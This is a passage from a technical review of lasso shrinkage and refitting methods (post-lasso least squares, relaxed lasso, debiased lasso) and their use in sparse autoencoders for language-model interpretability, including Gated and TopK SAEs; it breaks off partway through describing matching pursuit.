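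### False variables from shrinkage

Shrinkage can also make the lasso select false variables when there is no noise. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, tested the lasso on a problem that looks easy. They drew 1,000 independent normal predictors with 1,010 measurements each, gave 200 of them a coefficient of 4 and added noise of standard deviation 1. With predictors rescaled to length 1, each true coefficient is about 127 times the noise's standard deviation. Sorting the least squares estimates by size almost certainly ranks the 200 true variables first.

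They then lowered λ and recorded the order in which variables entered the lasso model. Over 100 repetitions, an average of only 32 true variables entered before the first false one. By the time the last true variable entered, the model had selected between 22 and 54 false ones, which on average made up 15% of the selected variables.

Su and colleagues attribute the false discoveries to what they call shrinkage noise. The lasso explains too little of each true predictor's contribution, and the unexplained parts add up in the residual, where an unrelated predictor may happen to correlate with them. A rough calculation along these lines predicts about 36 false discoveries, close to the 35 or so that the observed 15% corresponds to. With all 200 true predictors in the model, the part of the response that shrinkage leaves unexplained is λD_SG⁻¹s, a vector of length about 15.8λ. An unrelated predictor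 points in a random direction in 1,010 dimensions, so its inner product with this vector has a standard deviation of 15.8λ/√1010, or about 0.5λ. A predictor enters the model when the inner product exceeds λ in absolute value, which is about two standard deviations. By chance, this should happen for about 4.5% of the 800 unrelated predictors, or 36 of them.

Neither λ nor the size of the true coefficients affects this count. Stronger signals enter at a larger λ, but a larger λ also increases the shrinkage noise. Su and colleagues prove the general version for independent normal predictors when a fixed fraction of the coefficients is nonzero. In large problems, no choice of λ gives both few false variables and few missed true ones, even with infinitely strong signals and no noise. In the same setting, an L0 penalty with a suitable λ perfectly separates true variables from false ones when the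 nonzero coefficients are equal and very large.

The effect depends heavily on how many variables are active. In a second experiment, Su and colleagues used 250 measurements, 1,000 predictors and 18 true coefficients of about 9.3. When the last true variable entered, 13.4% of the selected variables were false with noise and 1.7% without it. Without noise, the lasso recovered the support perfectly in 75% of runs. This is consistent with the rough calculation, which predicts only 0.3 false variables per run.

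For an SAE with 4,000 random atoms in 512 dimensions and 20 active latents, the same calculation gives a false latent on about three inputs in a thousand, so shrinkage noise would hardly matter. The atoms in a trained dictionary overlap much more than random ones, which makes the problem worse.

False positives cost money in genetics because expensive laboratory work often follows a search for genetic variants linked to a trait. Keys, Chen and Lange (2017), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Model Selection in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, also attribute the lasso's false positives in these searches to shrinkage. They note that an analyst can correct the shrunken coefficients by estimating them again without the penalty. This doesn't remove the false variables that the lasso has already selected because of shrinkage.

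### The irrepresentable condition

With correlated predictors there may be no λ that selects the right model, even with unlimited data. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition that decides it. Leave noise aside and suppose the lasso has found exactly the true support S, with the right signs s. Shrinkage again leaves λD_SG⁻¹s unexplained. A predictor dⱼ outside S stays out only if its inner product with this remainder lies between −λ and λ. Dividing by λ gives the irrepresentable condition:

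|dⱼᵀD_SG⁻¹s| < 1 for every j outside S.

We use least squares to approximate the false predictor by a weighted sum of the true ones, then multiply each weight by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient. The products must add up to a number between −1 and 1. This condition does not depend on λ, so choosing a smaller λ cannot help.

The earlier three-atom example violates the condition because its weights add up to 1.2. If the true coefficients are 5, 2 and 0, the lasso with λ = 1 returns 3.57, 0.57 and 0.71. With λ = 0.01, the third coefficient is still nonzero, at 0.007. If the second true coefficient were −2, the weights would cancel and the lasso would set the third coefficient to zero.

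Zhao and Yu ran a similar example with 1,000 noisy measurements. Their false predictor was the sum of two thirds of each true predictor and some independent variation. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso picked the false predictor first and never dropped it, but a suitable λ gave the right model when they were −2 and 3.

They also proved that, for a fixed set of predictors, the condition is nearly necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right model. If the totals stay below 1 by a fixed margin and λ grows at a suitable rate, the probability of selecting the right model approaches one as the sample size grows. If the condition fails, no choice of λ makes that probability approach one.

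For randomly generated correlation matrices, Zhao and Yu found that the condition held 69% of the time with 8 true predictors out of 64, 19.5% of the time with 32 out of 256, and never in 1,000 draws with 64 out of 256. These matrices contain fairly strong correlations, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular data set, but they show how quickly the condition becomes hard to meet as the number of true predictors grows.

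Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds for q true predictors if all correlations are below 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed proportion. With 20 active latents, that limit is about 0.026. A dictionary of 4,000 atoms in 512 dimensions cannot meet it, because some pair of atoms must have a correlation of at least 0.04. This requirement is stricter than necessary, so the lasso could still find the right support on many inputs. Nonnegative codes also make the condition easier to satisfy, because all the signs are then positive and only totals above 1 violate it.

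Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to bias. The lasso shrinks the true coefficients too much, and correlated false predictors enter the model to compensate. They suggest shrinking large coefficients less, as an L0 penalty does, and accept that this would make the problem nonconvex.

### The case for shrinkage

Shrinkage helps when the signals are weak. Suppose every true coefficient is 1 or −1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Keeping all the raw coefficients gives a risk of 1 per coefficient, and so does setting them all to zero. Soft thresholding with λ around 0.73 lowers the risk to 0.70. No hard threshold lowers the risk below 1, because the coefficients it keeps are mostly ones that noise has made too large. In simulations by Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, the lasso similarly tended to predict better than best subset selection when the signal was weak and worse when it was strong.

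Geneticists call this kind of overestimation the winner's curse. With a true coefficient of 2 and a threshold of 3.72, a raw coefficient survives only if noise raises it by more than 1.72. Those that survive average 4.12 under hard thresholding, about twice the true value. Soft thresholding overcorrects, giving an average of 0.41. *Iterative hard thresholding in genome-wide association studies*, a later study of the method Keys and colleagues used, found that estimates of weak effects in simulated genetic data were likewise too large without shrinkage and too small with the lasso.

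Soft thresholding is also continuous. If a raw coefficient moves from 3.71 to 3.73, the soft-thresholded value goes from 0 to 0.01, while the hard-thresholded value jumps from 0 to 3.73. Tibshirani objected to the same instability in subset selection.

According to *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, shrinkage bias matters less when the aim is to predict a patient's risk than when it is to study which factors are associated with a disease. Researchers who read an SAE's activations as measurements of how strongly a feature is present are closer to the second case.

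The remaining argument is convexity, which rules out local minima that are not global. Hagiwara warns that with nonconvex penalties, local minima may make the estimates vary from one cross-validation training set to the next. But convexity also makes shrinkage unavoidable. To set every raw coefficient below λ to zero, a penalty on a single coefficient needs a slope of at least λ just to the right of zero. A convex penalty's slope never decreases, so it stays at least λ for all larger coefficients, and every surviving coefficient shrinks by at least λ. The L1 penalty shrinks them by exactly λ, the least possible for a convex penalty with that threshold. Shrinking large coefficients less while keeping the threshold therefore requires a nonconvex penalty or a second estimation step.

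## Refitting after selection: post-lasso least squares and the relaxed lasso

The simplest second step is to keep the lasso's support, the predictors with nonzero coefficients, and estimate their coefficients again by ordinary least squares (OLS). *Extensions of the Lasso*, a chapter of lecture notes, calls this the LARS–OLS hybrid, where LARS is least angle regression, an algorithm that can compute lasso solutions. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, call it OLS post-lasso, or post-lasso for short.

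The lasso's coefficients on its support are z_S = G⁻¹D_Sᵀx − λG⁻¹s. Refitting removes the second term. This requires solving only one small least squares problem, although an SAE would have to solve one for every input.

### What refitting changes

With orthonormal atoms, G is the identity, so the refit gives each selected atom its raw coefficient u. The lasso selects the atoms with |u| > λ, so the two steps together are hard thresholding at λ, which leaves u unchanged if |u| > λ and sets it to zero otherwise. In the running example, with λ = 1, the refitted coefficients are 5, 2, 0 and 0.

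No such rule applies to single coefficients when atoms are correlated, because whether an atom enters the support depends on the others. In the earlier three-atom example, the lasso changed least squares coefficients of 5, 2 and 0.8 to 3.57, 0.57 and 1.51. All three are nonzero, so the refit restores the original values, lowering the third coefficient and raising the other two. When the true coefficients were 5, 2 and 0, the lasso wrongly gave the third atom a coefficient of 0.71. Without noise, least squares on all three atoms returns exactly 5, 2 and 0, so the refit also corrects the false selection.

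With noise, the third coefficient would be close to zero but not exactly zero. Lederer (2013) proves in *Trust, but verify* that the refit has the same support as the lasso with probability one, so any false variables the lasso selects stay in the model.

A missed variable distorts the coefficients of the variables correlated with it. Suppose two atoms have a correlation of 0.6 and true coefficients of 5 and 0.5. At λ = 1 the lasso drops the second atom and gives the first a coefficient of 4.3. Refitting raises that coefficient to 5.3, because it also accounts for the part of the second atom that points in the same direction as the first.

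### Convergence rates with imperfect selection

Belloni and Chernozhukov compared the two methods by how fast the error of their fitted values shrinks as the number of measurements n grows. Let s be the number of predictors in the true model, p the number of candidates and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If the true predictors were known, least squares on them would give a root mean square error of about σ√(s/n). The lasso's error is of order σ√(s log p/n), and it cannot be of a smaller order if the lasso selects all the true predictors. For p = 1000, the extra factor √(log p) is about 2.6.

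If the lasso finds exactly the right support, the refit is the estimate the fully informed analyst would have computed, and the factor disappears. If the lasso finds every true predictor plus a number of false ones that becomes negligible compared with s, the refit still has a strictly faster rate than the lasso. In the general case, where the lasso may miss true predictors, the refit has the same rate as the lasso.

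The general result is the most useful one, since perfect selection requires large coefficients and nearly uncorrelated predictors. Belloni and Chernozhukov explain it by noting that the lasso misses only predictors with relatively small coefficients. Orthonormal predictors with noise of standard deviation 1 show why this is enough:

- The lasso's shrinkage adds about λ² to the squared error for each large coefficient it keeps. At the universal threshold, λ² is 2 log p.
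- The refit avoids this cost but loses the whole of any true coefficient that the lasso missed. Such a coefficient had a raw value below λ, so its true value is unlikely to be much above λ, and the loss is again about λ² at most.
- A false variable enters only if its noise exceeds λ, so it adds slightly more than λ². Belloni and Chernozhukov prove that, under their conditions, the number of false variables is at most of the same order as s.

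Each selection mistake therefore costs the refit about as much as shrinkage costs the lasso on each true coefficient.

The proof assumes that small groups of predictors are not nearly collinear and that λ is large enough to exceed the noise in every predictor. The second assumption matters in practice because cross-validation tends to choose a smaller λ for the lasso. In the earlier example with 1,000 orthonormal predictors, ten of them with a true coefficient of 10, refitting at the universal threshold of 3.72 lowers the expected total squared error from 148 to 13. At λ = 1.95, the best value for the lasso itself, refitting raises the error from 61 to 291, because about 51 noise coefficients pass the threshold and refitting removes the shrinkage that had kept most of them near zero. An analyst who plans to refit should therefore choose λ by the error of the refit, not that of the lasso.

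Belloni and Chernozhukov also ran simulations with 100 measurements of 500 predictors. Every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.5, and five predictors had equal nonzero coefficients. With very small coefficients, the lasso and the refit did about equally well, and with intermediate ones, the refit was clearly better. With large ones, dropping the lasso's smallest coefficients before refitting helped. Belloni and Chernozhukov suggest dropping as many as possible while keeping at least half of the refit's improvement in fit over the lasso.

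### The relaxed lasso

Full refitting removes all the shrinkage, which is too much when signals are weak. The relaxed lasso, which Meinshausen introduced in *Relaxed Lasso* (2007), makes the amount adjustable. It uses λ to choose the support and a number φ between 0 and 1 to set the shrinkage. In the convention used here, it minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + φλ‖z‖₁

over the codes z that are zero outside the lasso's support at λ. Setting φ = 1 gives the lasso and φ = 0 gives the least squares refit. With orthonormal atoms, the relaxed lasso subtracts φλ from the magnitude of every raw coefficient above λ and sets the rest to zero. In the running example, φ = 0.5 gives 4.5, 1.5, 0 and 0.

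Meinshausen proposed the relaxed lasso because the lasso converges slowly when the number of predictors grows quickly with the number of measurements. Suppose the number of true predictors is fixed and log p grows like √n. By the rate above, the lasso's squared error falls like (log p)/n, or 1/√n, so four times as much data only halves it. The squared error of least squares on the true predictors falls like 1/n, so the same increase in data divides it by four. Meinshausen showed that the two-stage procedure overcomes the lasso's slow rate. A large λ can keep the noise variables out while a small φ prevents that λ from shrinking the true coefficients.

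Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a simpler version, which is a weighted average of the two fits:

φ · (lasso) + (1 − φ) · (least squares on the lasso's support).

Its coefficients on the support are G⁻¹D_Sᵀx − φλG⁻¹s, so φ multiplies the shrinkage term. For orthonormal atoms this is identical to Meinshausen's version, but the two can differ when a coefficient changes sign between the lasso and the refit. In the three-atom example with a third least squares coefficient of −0.3, the lasso at λ = 1 gives 3.57, 0.57 and 0.41. With φ = 0.25, the average gives 4.64, 1.64 and −0.12. Meinshausen's version gives 4.57, 1.57 and 0, because it still has an L1 penalty and can set further coefficients to zero.

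The R package glmnet, which fits the lasso, also uses the average. In its guide, *The Relaxed Lasso*, Hastie, Narasimhan and Tibshirani explain that cross-validation can choose φ and λ together, with φ taken by default from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They say this typically selects fewer variables than the lasso alone.

### One scaling factor for the whole fit

A simpler correction multiplies every lasso coefficient by the same number. Hagiwara derived the factor that minimises the expected prediction error. Replacing the expectations in the formula with observed values gives

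α = 1 + (λ‖z‖₁ − σ²k)/‖x̂‖²,

where k is the number of nonzero coefficients. The term λ‖z‖₁ is the inner product of the reconstruction and the residual, by the earlier identity. The term σ²k reduces the factor because part of the fit is noise.

In the running example, ‖z‖₁ = 5 and ‖x̂‖² = 17. Without noise, the factor is 1 + 5/17 ≈ 1.29, and the lasso's coefficients of 4 and 1 become 5.18 and 1.29. The larger one is now slightly too big, and the smaller one is still well below its raw value of 2. No single factor can restore both coefficients, but this one removes about three quarters of the squared error that shrinkage caused in them. With σ = 1, the factor would be only 1.18.

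Hagiwara's method adds no tuning parameter and needs only the lasso solution and an estimate of the noise. Hagiwara also derives a formula for the prediction error of the rescaled fit, so the analyst can choose λ without cross-validation. In a small numerical experiment, the rescaled lasso predicted better than the ordinary lasso, and choosing λ with the formula reliably gave a suitably sparse model.

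### Comparisons across signal strengths

Hastie and colleagues carried out the most thorough comparison of the lasso, the relaxed lasso, forward stepwise regression and best subset selection. They were responding to a 2016 paper in which Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used a modern optimisation solver to run best subset selection on much larger problems than before. In that paper's simulations, best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso, but Hastie and colleagues suspected that the simulated signals were unrealistically strong.

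Hastie and colleagues measured signal strength by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise. At an SNR of 1, even a perfect model explains only half the variance of the response. In their experience, explaining that much is already rare with noisy observational data, where 20% may be more typical. Bertsimas and colleagues had used SNRs from about 2 to 10. Hastie and colleagues used ten SNRs from 0.05 to 6, combined with three levels of correlation between neighbouring predictors (0, 0.35 and 0.7), four patterns of true coefficients and four problem sizes. They tuned each method on a separate validation set as large as the training set and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

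The table shows the problem sizes and the average time to compute all the candidate models for one data set. The two crossover points apply to a correlation of 0.35 and equal true coefficients on the first five predictors.

| Measurements | Predictors | True predictors | SNR above which best subset beats the lasso | Time, best subset | Time, relaxed lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1.22 | 3.4 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
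| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.42 | about 120 minutes | 0.009 seconds |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | often none up to 6 | about 126 minutes | 0.011 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | often none up to 6 | about 144 minutes | 0.021 seconds |

Forward stepwise regression performed much like best subset selection, which beat the lasso only when the signal was strong. The relaxed lasso matched or beat every other method in nearly all settings, because φ was tuned on a validation set and could be near 1 for weak signals and smaller for strong ones. It also selected about as few variables as best subset selection, except when the signal was weak. The ordinary lasso selected many more, because shrinkage made its sparser models predict poorly.

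The comparison may understate how well best subset selection performs on the two largest problems. Hastie and colleagues gave the solver three minutes for each subset size, and with 1,000 predictors it proved its answer optimal for fewer than two of the 50 sizes on average. They compared the methods only on prediction and the number of variables selected, and they warn that the results could differ if the methods were judged on whether they select the right variables. The differences in the share of variance explained were small overall, which in their view favours methods that are easy to compute.

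Huang (2021) replaced least squares in the second stage with boosting, which builds up the coefficients of the selected variables in many small steps. On the same simulation design, this did as well as the relaxed lasso and in some cases gave a sparser model.

### When refitting makes the estimates worse

Refitting amplifies the coefficients of falsely selected variables. With orthonormal predictors and λ = 3.72, a pure-noise coefficient of 3.9 becomes 0.18 in the lasso and returns to 3.9 in the refit. The lasso gives small coefficients to variables that only just entered the model, which are the ones most likely to be false.

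The same effect appears in the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely the fitted values follow the noise. Least squares on k predictors chosen in advance has k degrees of freedom. Choosing the predictors from the data adds more, because the search favours predictors that happen to fit the noise. In the lasso, shrinkage exactly offsets this increase, so the degrees of freedom equal the expected number of selected variables. Refitting removes the offset. In an example with 70 measurements and 30 predictors, Hastie and colleagues found that the fully refitted lasso had more degrees of freedom than it had selected variables, though fewer than stepwise or best subset selection.

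Correlation between the selected predictors makes overfitting worse. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each least squares coefficient is about 50 times what it would be without the correlation. Least squares can estimate their combined effect well, but not their separate effects. Lederer tested this with 1,000 candidate predictors, all equally correlated. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, except in the second row of the table, where it was 0.1. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs. The coefficient error is the distance between the estimated and true coefficient vectors.

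| Measurements | True predictors | Correlation | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, refit | Coefficient error, lasso | Coefficient error, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.00095 | 0.00085 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 2.19 | 3.51 |

In the last row, the refitted coefficients were further from the true coefficients than a vector of zeros, whose error was 2.68. The lasso had missed 8 of the 20 true predictors on average and selected 51 false ones. Lederer attributes the failure to the combination of strong correlation and many true variables. With only two true predictors, refitting halved the prediction error at the same correlation. The variance of the signal was about 1,200 times that of the noise, so a weak overall signal did not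 cause the failure.

Lederer also proposes a test of whether to refit that uses only known quantities. Refitting adds λG⁻¹s to the lasso's coefficients. The test computes the share of coefficients for which this change has the opposite sign to the coefficient, so that refitting would move it towards zero or past it. Lederer proposes refitting for prediction if the share is at most 0.4, and for estimating the coefficients if it is at most 0.2. In the three-atom example the share is one third, which meets the cut-off for prediction but not for estimation. Across six simulated settings, following this rule gave errors close to those of whichever method was better. Lederer used the same two cut-offs in every setting, but their relative size is based partly on these simulations, so they are not an independent test of the rule.

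Chzhen, Hebiri and Salmon (2017), in *On Lasso refitting strategies*, object that refitted coefficients are hard to interpret when their signs change. In the example with a third least squares coefficient of −0.3, the lasso estimate of that coefficient is 0.41, so refitting changes its sign. They recommend constraining the least squares refit so that no coefficient takes the opposite sign to its lasso estimate, which here gives 4.82, 1.82 and 0. In their simulations, this did better on average than the plain refit.

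They also found a case where the lasso estimated the coefficients better than any of the refits. They took 1,000 predictors from a leukemia data set with 72 samples and generated responses from 20 of those predictors. The SNR was 4 on the scale used by Hastie and colleagues, which is a strong signal, but there were fewer than four samples for each true coefficient. With 200 predictors, five true coefficients and much less noise, most of the refits improved on the lasso.

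### Confidence intervals and the debiased lasso

Standard software will report confidence intervals and significance tests for a refit as if it were an ordinary regression. These are usually wrong because they assume the analyst chose the predictors before seeing the data. Hesterberg and colleagues give the example of ten predictors unrelated to the response. An analyst who picks the best-fitting one and tests it at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding it significant. They also quote a textbook by Allan Miller, which cites simulation studies in which nominal 95% confidence regions computed after variable selection contained the true values perhaps half the time.

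Statisticians developed the debiased lasso, also called the desparsified lasso, to give valid confidence intervals for single coefficients. It adds a correction based on the residual to the lasso solution z, giving b = z + MDᵀ(x − Dz), where M is an approximate inverse of DᵀD. An exact inverse would give ordinary least squares on all the predictors, but none exists when there are more predictors than measurements. If the true model is sparse enough and M is a good enough approximation, the remaining bias is small compared with the noise, and each entry of b is approximately normal around the true coefficient. The correction applies to every predictor, whether or not the lasso selected it, so the intervals do not depend on the lasso selecting the right predictors. However, the estimates are no longer sparse. With orthonormal atoms, M is the identity, and in the running example the debiased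 lasso returns all four raw coefficients, 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3.

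## Refitting and separate magnitude estimates in sparse autoencoders

Refitting an SAE's activations exactly would require a separate least squares fit for every word, so early researchers looked for a single correction that would work for all inputs.

### Retraining without the penalty

Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 2,048 latents for activation vectors with 512 entries, and an average of between 13 and 81 latents were active per input. They averaged the squared error over the entries and used a penalty coefficient of 0.002, so λ was 0.512, the same as in the earlier example in SAE units.

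To measure shrinkage, they divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of its input. This norm ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the sixth.

To correct the shrinkage, they gave each latent a scale, a number that multiplies its activation before decoding. They then continued training on the same 100 million tokens of text without the L1 penalty and compared versions that trained different parameters. Whenever the encoder could change, even if only in its offsets, far more latents became active. Without the penalty, activating one more latent can usually lower the squared error a little. In the versions they recommend, the encoder is frozen, which fixes the support on every input.

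The table shows the improvement averaged across the six layers. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and the perplexity gap is how much perplexity rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations.

| Parameters that could change | Cut in squared error | Cut in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| All, with the penalty kept (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scales | 6.0% | 15.6% |
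| Scales and decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales, decoder offset and atoms | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The last version raised the norm ratio in the first five layers to between 0.92 and 0.98. It also did more than undo shrinkage, since squared error fell most in the sixth layer, by 12%, even though that layer initially had almost no loss of length. The new atoms pointed in nearly the same directions as the old ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983.

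If every latent's activation shrank by the same amount, as in the single-atom case, weak latents would need larger scales than strong ones and firing frequency would make no difference. Wright and Sharkey found that the scales in the fifth layer did fall with the logarithm of activation strength (correlation −0.71), but also rose with the logarithm of firing frequency (correlation 0.79, or 0.65 after controlling for strength).

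Wright and Sharkey did not find the cause. They suspect that overlapping features accidentally trigger a larger share of activations in rare latents than in common ones. If so, a larger scale would magnify these false activations along with the real ones, and training would settle on smaller scales for rare latents, which fits the correlation.

They also recognised the parallel with post-lasso least squares, for which they cite Belloni and Chernozhukov.

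### Why one scale per latent is not a refit

A refit solves for the magnitudes again on each input, whereas a scale multiplies a latent's activation by the same factor on every input. Suppose a latent's raw coefficient is 5 on half of the inputs where it fires and 2 on the other half. With λ = 1, its activations are 4 and 1. Restoring the 4 to 5 would take a multiplier of 1.25, and restoring the 1 to 2 would take a multiplier of 2. The best single multiplier is 1.29, the same as Hagiwara's factor for the running example. It gives 5.18 and 1.29, so it restores neither coefficient.

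Adding 1 to the activation whenever the latent is on would restore both values exactly, but only if the latent is always at right angles to the other active ones. With correlated atoms, the amount of shrinkage depends on which other latents are active. In the earlier examples with λ = 1, the first atom shrank by 1 when it was active alone, by 0.625 alongside an atom with correlation 0.6, and by 1.43 in the group of three. A least squares refit on each input can undo the shrinkage in all three cases, but no fixed scale and shift can.

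### The Gated SAE

Rajamanoharan and colleagues built selection and magnitude estimation into a single network, the Gated SAE, and trained them together. Its encoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate value g and a magnitude m:

g = W(x − b) + c, m = ReLU(W′(x − b) + c′).

The latent's activation is m if g is positive and zero otherwise. To save parameters, each row of W′ is the corresponding row of W times a learned positive number. Each latent therefore has only two more parameters than in an ordinary SAE, the multiplier and the second offset.

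In the running example, a gate offset of −1 gives gate values of 4, 1, −0.2 and −0.7, so only the first two latents are on. The magnitudes, with no offset and a multiplier of 1, are 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3. The activations are then 5, 2, 0 and 0, the same as after refitting.

The training loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖².

- The first term is the reconstruction error of the SAE's actual output. It trains the magnitudes and the dictionary, and no penalty applies to the magnitudes.
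- The second term is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, which keeps most gates closed. A penalty on the number of open gates would not work with gradient descent, because that number changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else.
- The third term stops the penalty from closing every gate. Here x̂′ is the reconstruction that the decoder would produce if the positive gate values were the activations. To keep it low, the gate values have to be large for latents that help to reconstruct the input. The decoder in this term is a frozen copy, so the term trains the gates but not the dictionary.

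The second and third terms together are the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE with a fixed decoder. The gate values therefore shrink as lasso coefficients do, but this does no direct harm because the SAE uses only their signs. The gate selects the active features, as the lasso selects variables, and the magnitudes set their values, as the refit does. Unlike the statistical procedure, the SAE learns its dictionary at the same time, from reconstructions without the penalty.

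Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested these choices on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. Performance fell when they let the third term train the decoder as well, which supports keeping the penalty away from the dictionary. The gate and the magnitude are still not fully separate, because they share the directions in W, which the penalty affects. But giving the two paths entirely separate weights made performance slightly worse. Removing the learned multiplier, so that the paths differed only in their offsets, also reduced performance slightly.

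They then compared Gated and ordinary SAEs on GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. At many of the places they tested, the Gated SAE preserved the language model's performance equally well with half as many active latents. Human raters who didn't know which kind of SAE each feature came from judged 342 features from the two larger models as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so they were at least about as interpretable as ordinary ones.

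### Measuring shrinkage with γ

To check whether the Gated SAE removed shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined the relative reconstruction bias, γ. Its reciprocal, 1/γ, is the single factor that minimises the average squared error when it multiplies every reconstruction. Setting the slope of that error to zero gives

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ᵀx],

where E is the average over inputs. If γ = 1, no common rescaling would help. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too short. The lasso solution in the running example has γ = 17/22 ≈ 0.77.

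An exact lasso solution has γ below 1 unless every coefficient is zero, because the denominator of γ exceeds the numerator by the average penalty. This follows from the earlier identity, x̂ᵀx = ‖x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The norm ratio, as noted earlier, can be below 1 without any shrinkage. When γ = 1, E[x̂ᵀx] equals E‖x̂‖², and expanding the squared error gives

E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖².

On average, the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, so Pythagoras' theorem applies, with the input as the hypotenuse and the reconstruction as one of the shorter sides. In the running example, the refit has γ = 1 but is shorter than the input (5.39 against 5.45) because it leaves out the two smallest coefficients. Stretching the refit to the length of the input would increase the error.

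The norm ratios of about 0.93 that Wright and Sharkey found after retraining are therefore not evidence of remaining shrinkage. An unbiased SAE that failed to explain 14% of the inputs' squared length would have the same ratio. Training the scales and the decoder offset to convergence without a penalty makes γ equal to 1 on the training data. If γ had any other value, multiplying the scales and the offset by a common factor would lower the error.

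Individual activations can still be wrong when γ = 1, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, the rescaled values of 5.18 and 1.29 are both wrong, yet they give γ = 1.

On GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B, Gated SAEs had γ close to 1. Ordinary SAEs had γ below 1, and on GELU-1L it fell further as the penalty grew. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was 0.77 for an ordinary SAE with about 10 active latents and 0.88 for one with about 28. A few ordinary SAEs on Gemma-7B had γ far above 1, up to 2.18, but fewer than 14% of their latents were in use, so their training had probably gone wrong in other ways.

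### Solving for the magnitudes on each input

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage by doing a true refit on each input. They ran the encoder to find which latents were active, then kept that set and the decoder fixed and used gradient descent to find the nonnegative activations with the lowest squared error. They cite the relaxed lasso and K-SVD as earlier examples. Since the activations can't become negative, this is also the sign-preserving refit that Chzhen and colleagues recommended for the lasso.

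Evidence of shrinkage comes from the average change in the activations after refitting, which should be an increase if the penalty has shrunk them. A lower error after refitting is not enough to show shrinkage, because an encoder that computes the whole code in one pass makes mistakes even without a penalty, and refitting corrects those too.

Gao and colleagues found this increase in SAEs with an L1 penalty. In TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, the changes were smaller, with no overall tendency to increase or decrease. Refitting lowered the squared error and improved the language model's predictions for both kinds, but closed only part of the gap between them.

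In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a small artificial network with known features. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, and each feature is present on 5% of inputs. The network learned to represent 22 features well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and refitted the activations on 5,000 new inputs.

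| SAE | Average active latents | Squared error removed by refitting | Average change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The last column confirms Gao and colleagues' result. The TopK encoder's activations were also inaccurate, since refitting removed almost two thirds of the error, but they were too high about as much as they were too low.

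The error would probably fall much less in a language model. Four atoms span half of an eight-dimensional space, so adjusting their magnitudes can correct a large part of any error, whereas fifty atoms span only about a tenth of a 512-dimensional space.

Bal's figures also show why reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. Before refitting, the average error was 0.0143 for the L1 SAEs and 0.0106 for the TopK SAEs. Applying the percentages in the table to these errors gives roughly 0.0013 and 0.0037, so the L1 SAEs would reconstruct better after refitting. Yet the TopK SAEs had learned an atom close to each of the 22 represented features, while the L1 SAEs had done so for only 77% of them on average.

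Refitting can also change the results of experiments that use SAE latents to alter a model's behaviour. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied a group of 12 latents related to grammatical number in Llama-3.1-8B. They took pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and computed the difference between their codes on these latents. Adding the decoded difference to the activations on one sentence could make the model prefer "are" to "is", or the reverse.

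With the encoder's codes, this switched the model's preference on 175 of 304 new inputs. Zhang and colleagues then used refitted codes, scaling the added vectors to the same total length. This removed eleven of the switches and added one. When they instead chose the scale so that the model's whole output distribution changed by as much as it had with the encoder's codes, the refitted codes gave the same result as the encoder's on all 304 inputs. The refit had therefore mainly changed the strength of the intervention, and matching lengths did not fully correct for this. Zhang and colleagues do not treat either code as the correct one.

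### Replacing the encoder with greedy pursuit

A refit keeps the encoder's choice of latents. In a 2024 progress update from the GDM Mech Interp Team, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, Lewis Smith instead discarded the encoder and kept only the dictionary. His method, which he calls inference-time optimisation, uses a search algorithm to choose both the latents and their activations for each input.

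The simplest such algorithm is matching pursuit:

1. Start with the input as the residual.
2. Find the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, and use that inner product as its coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.
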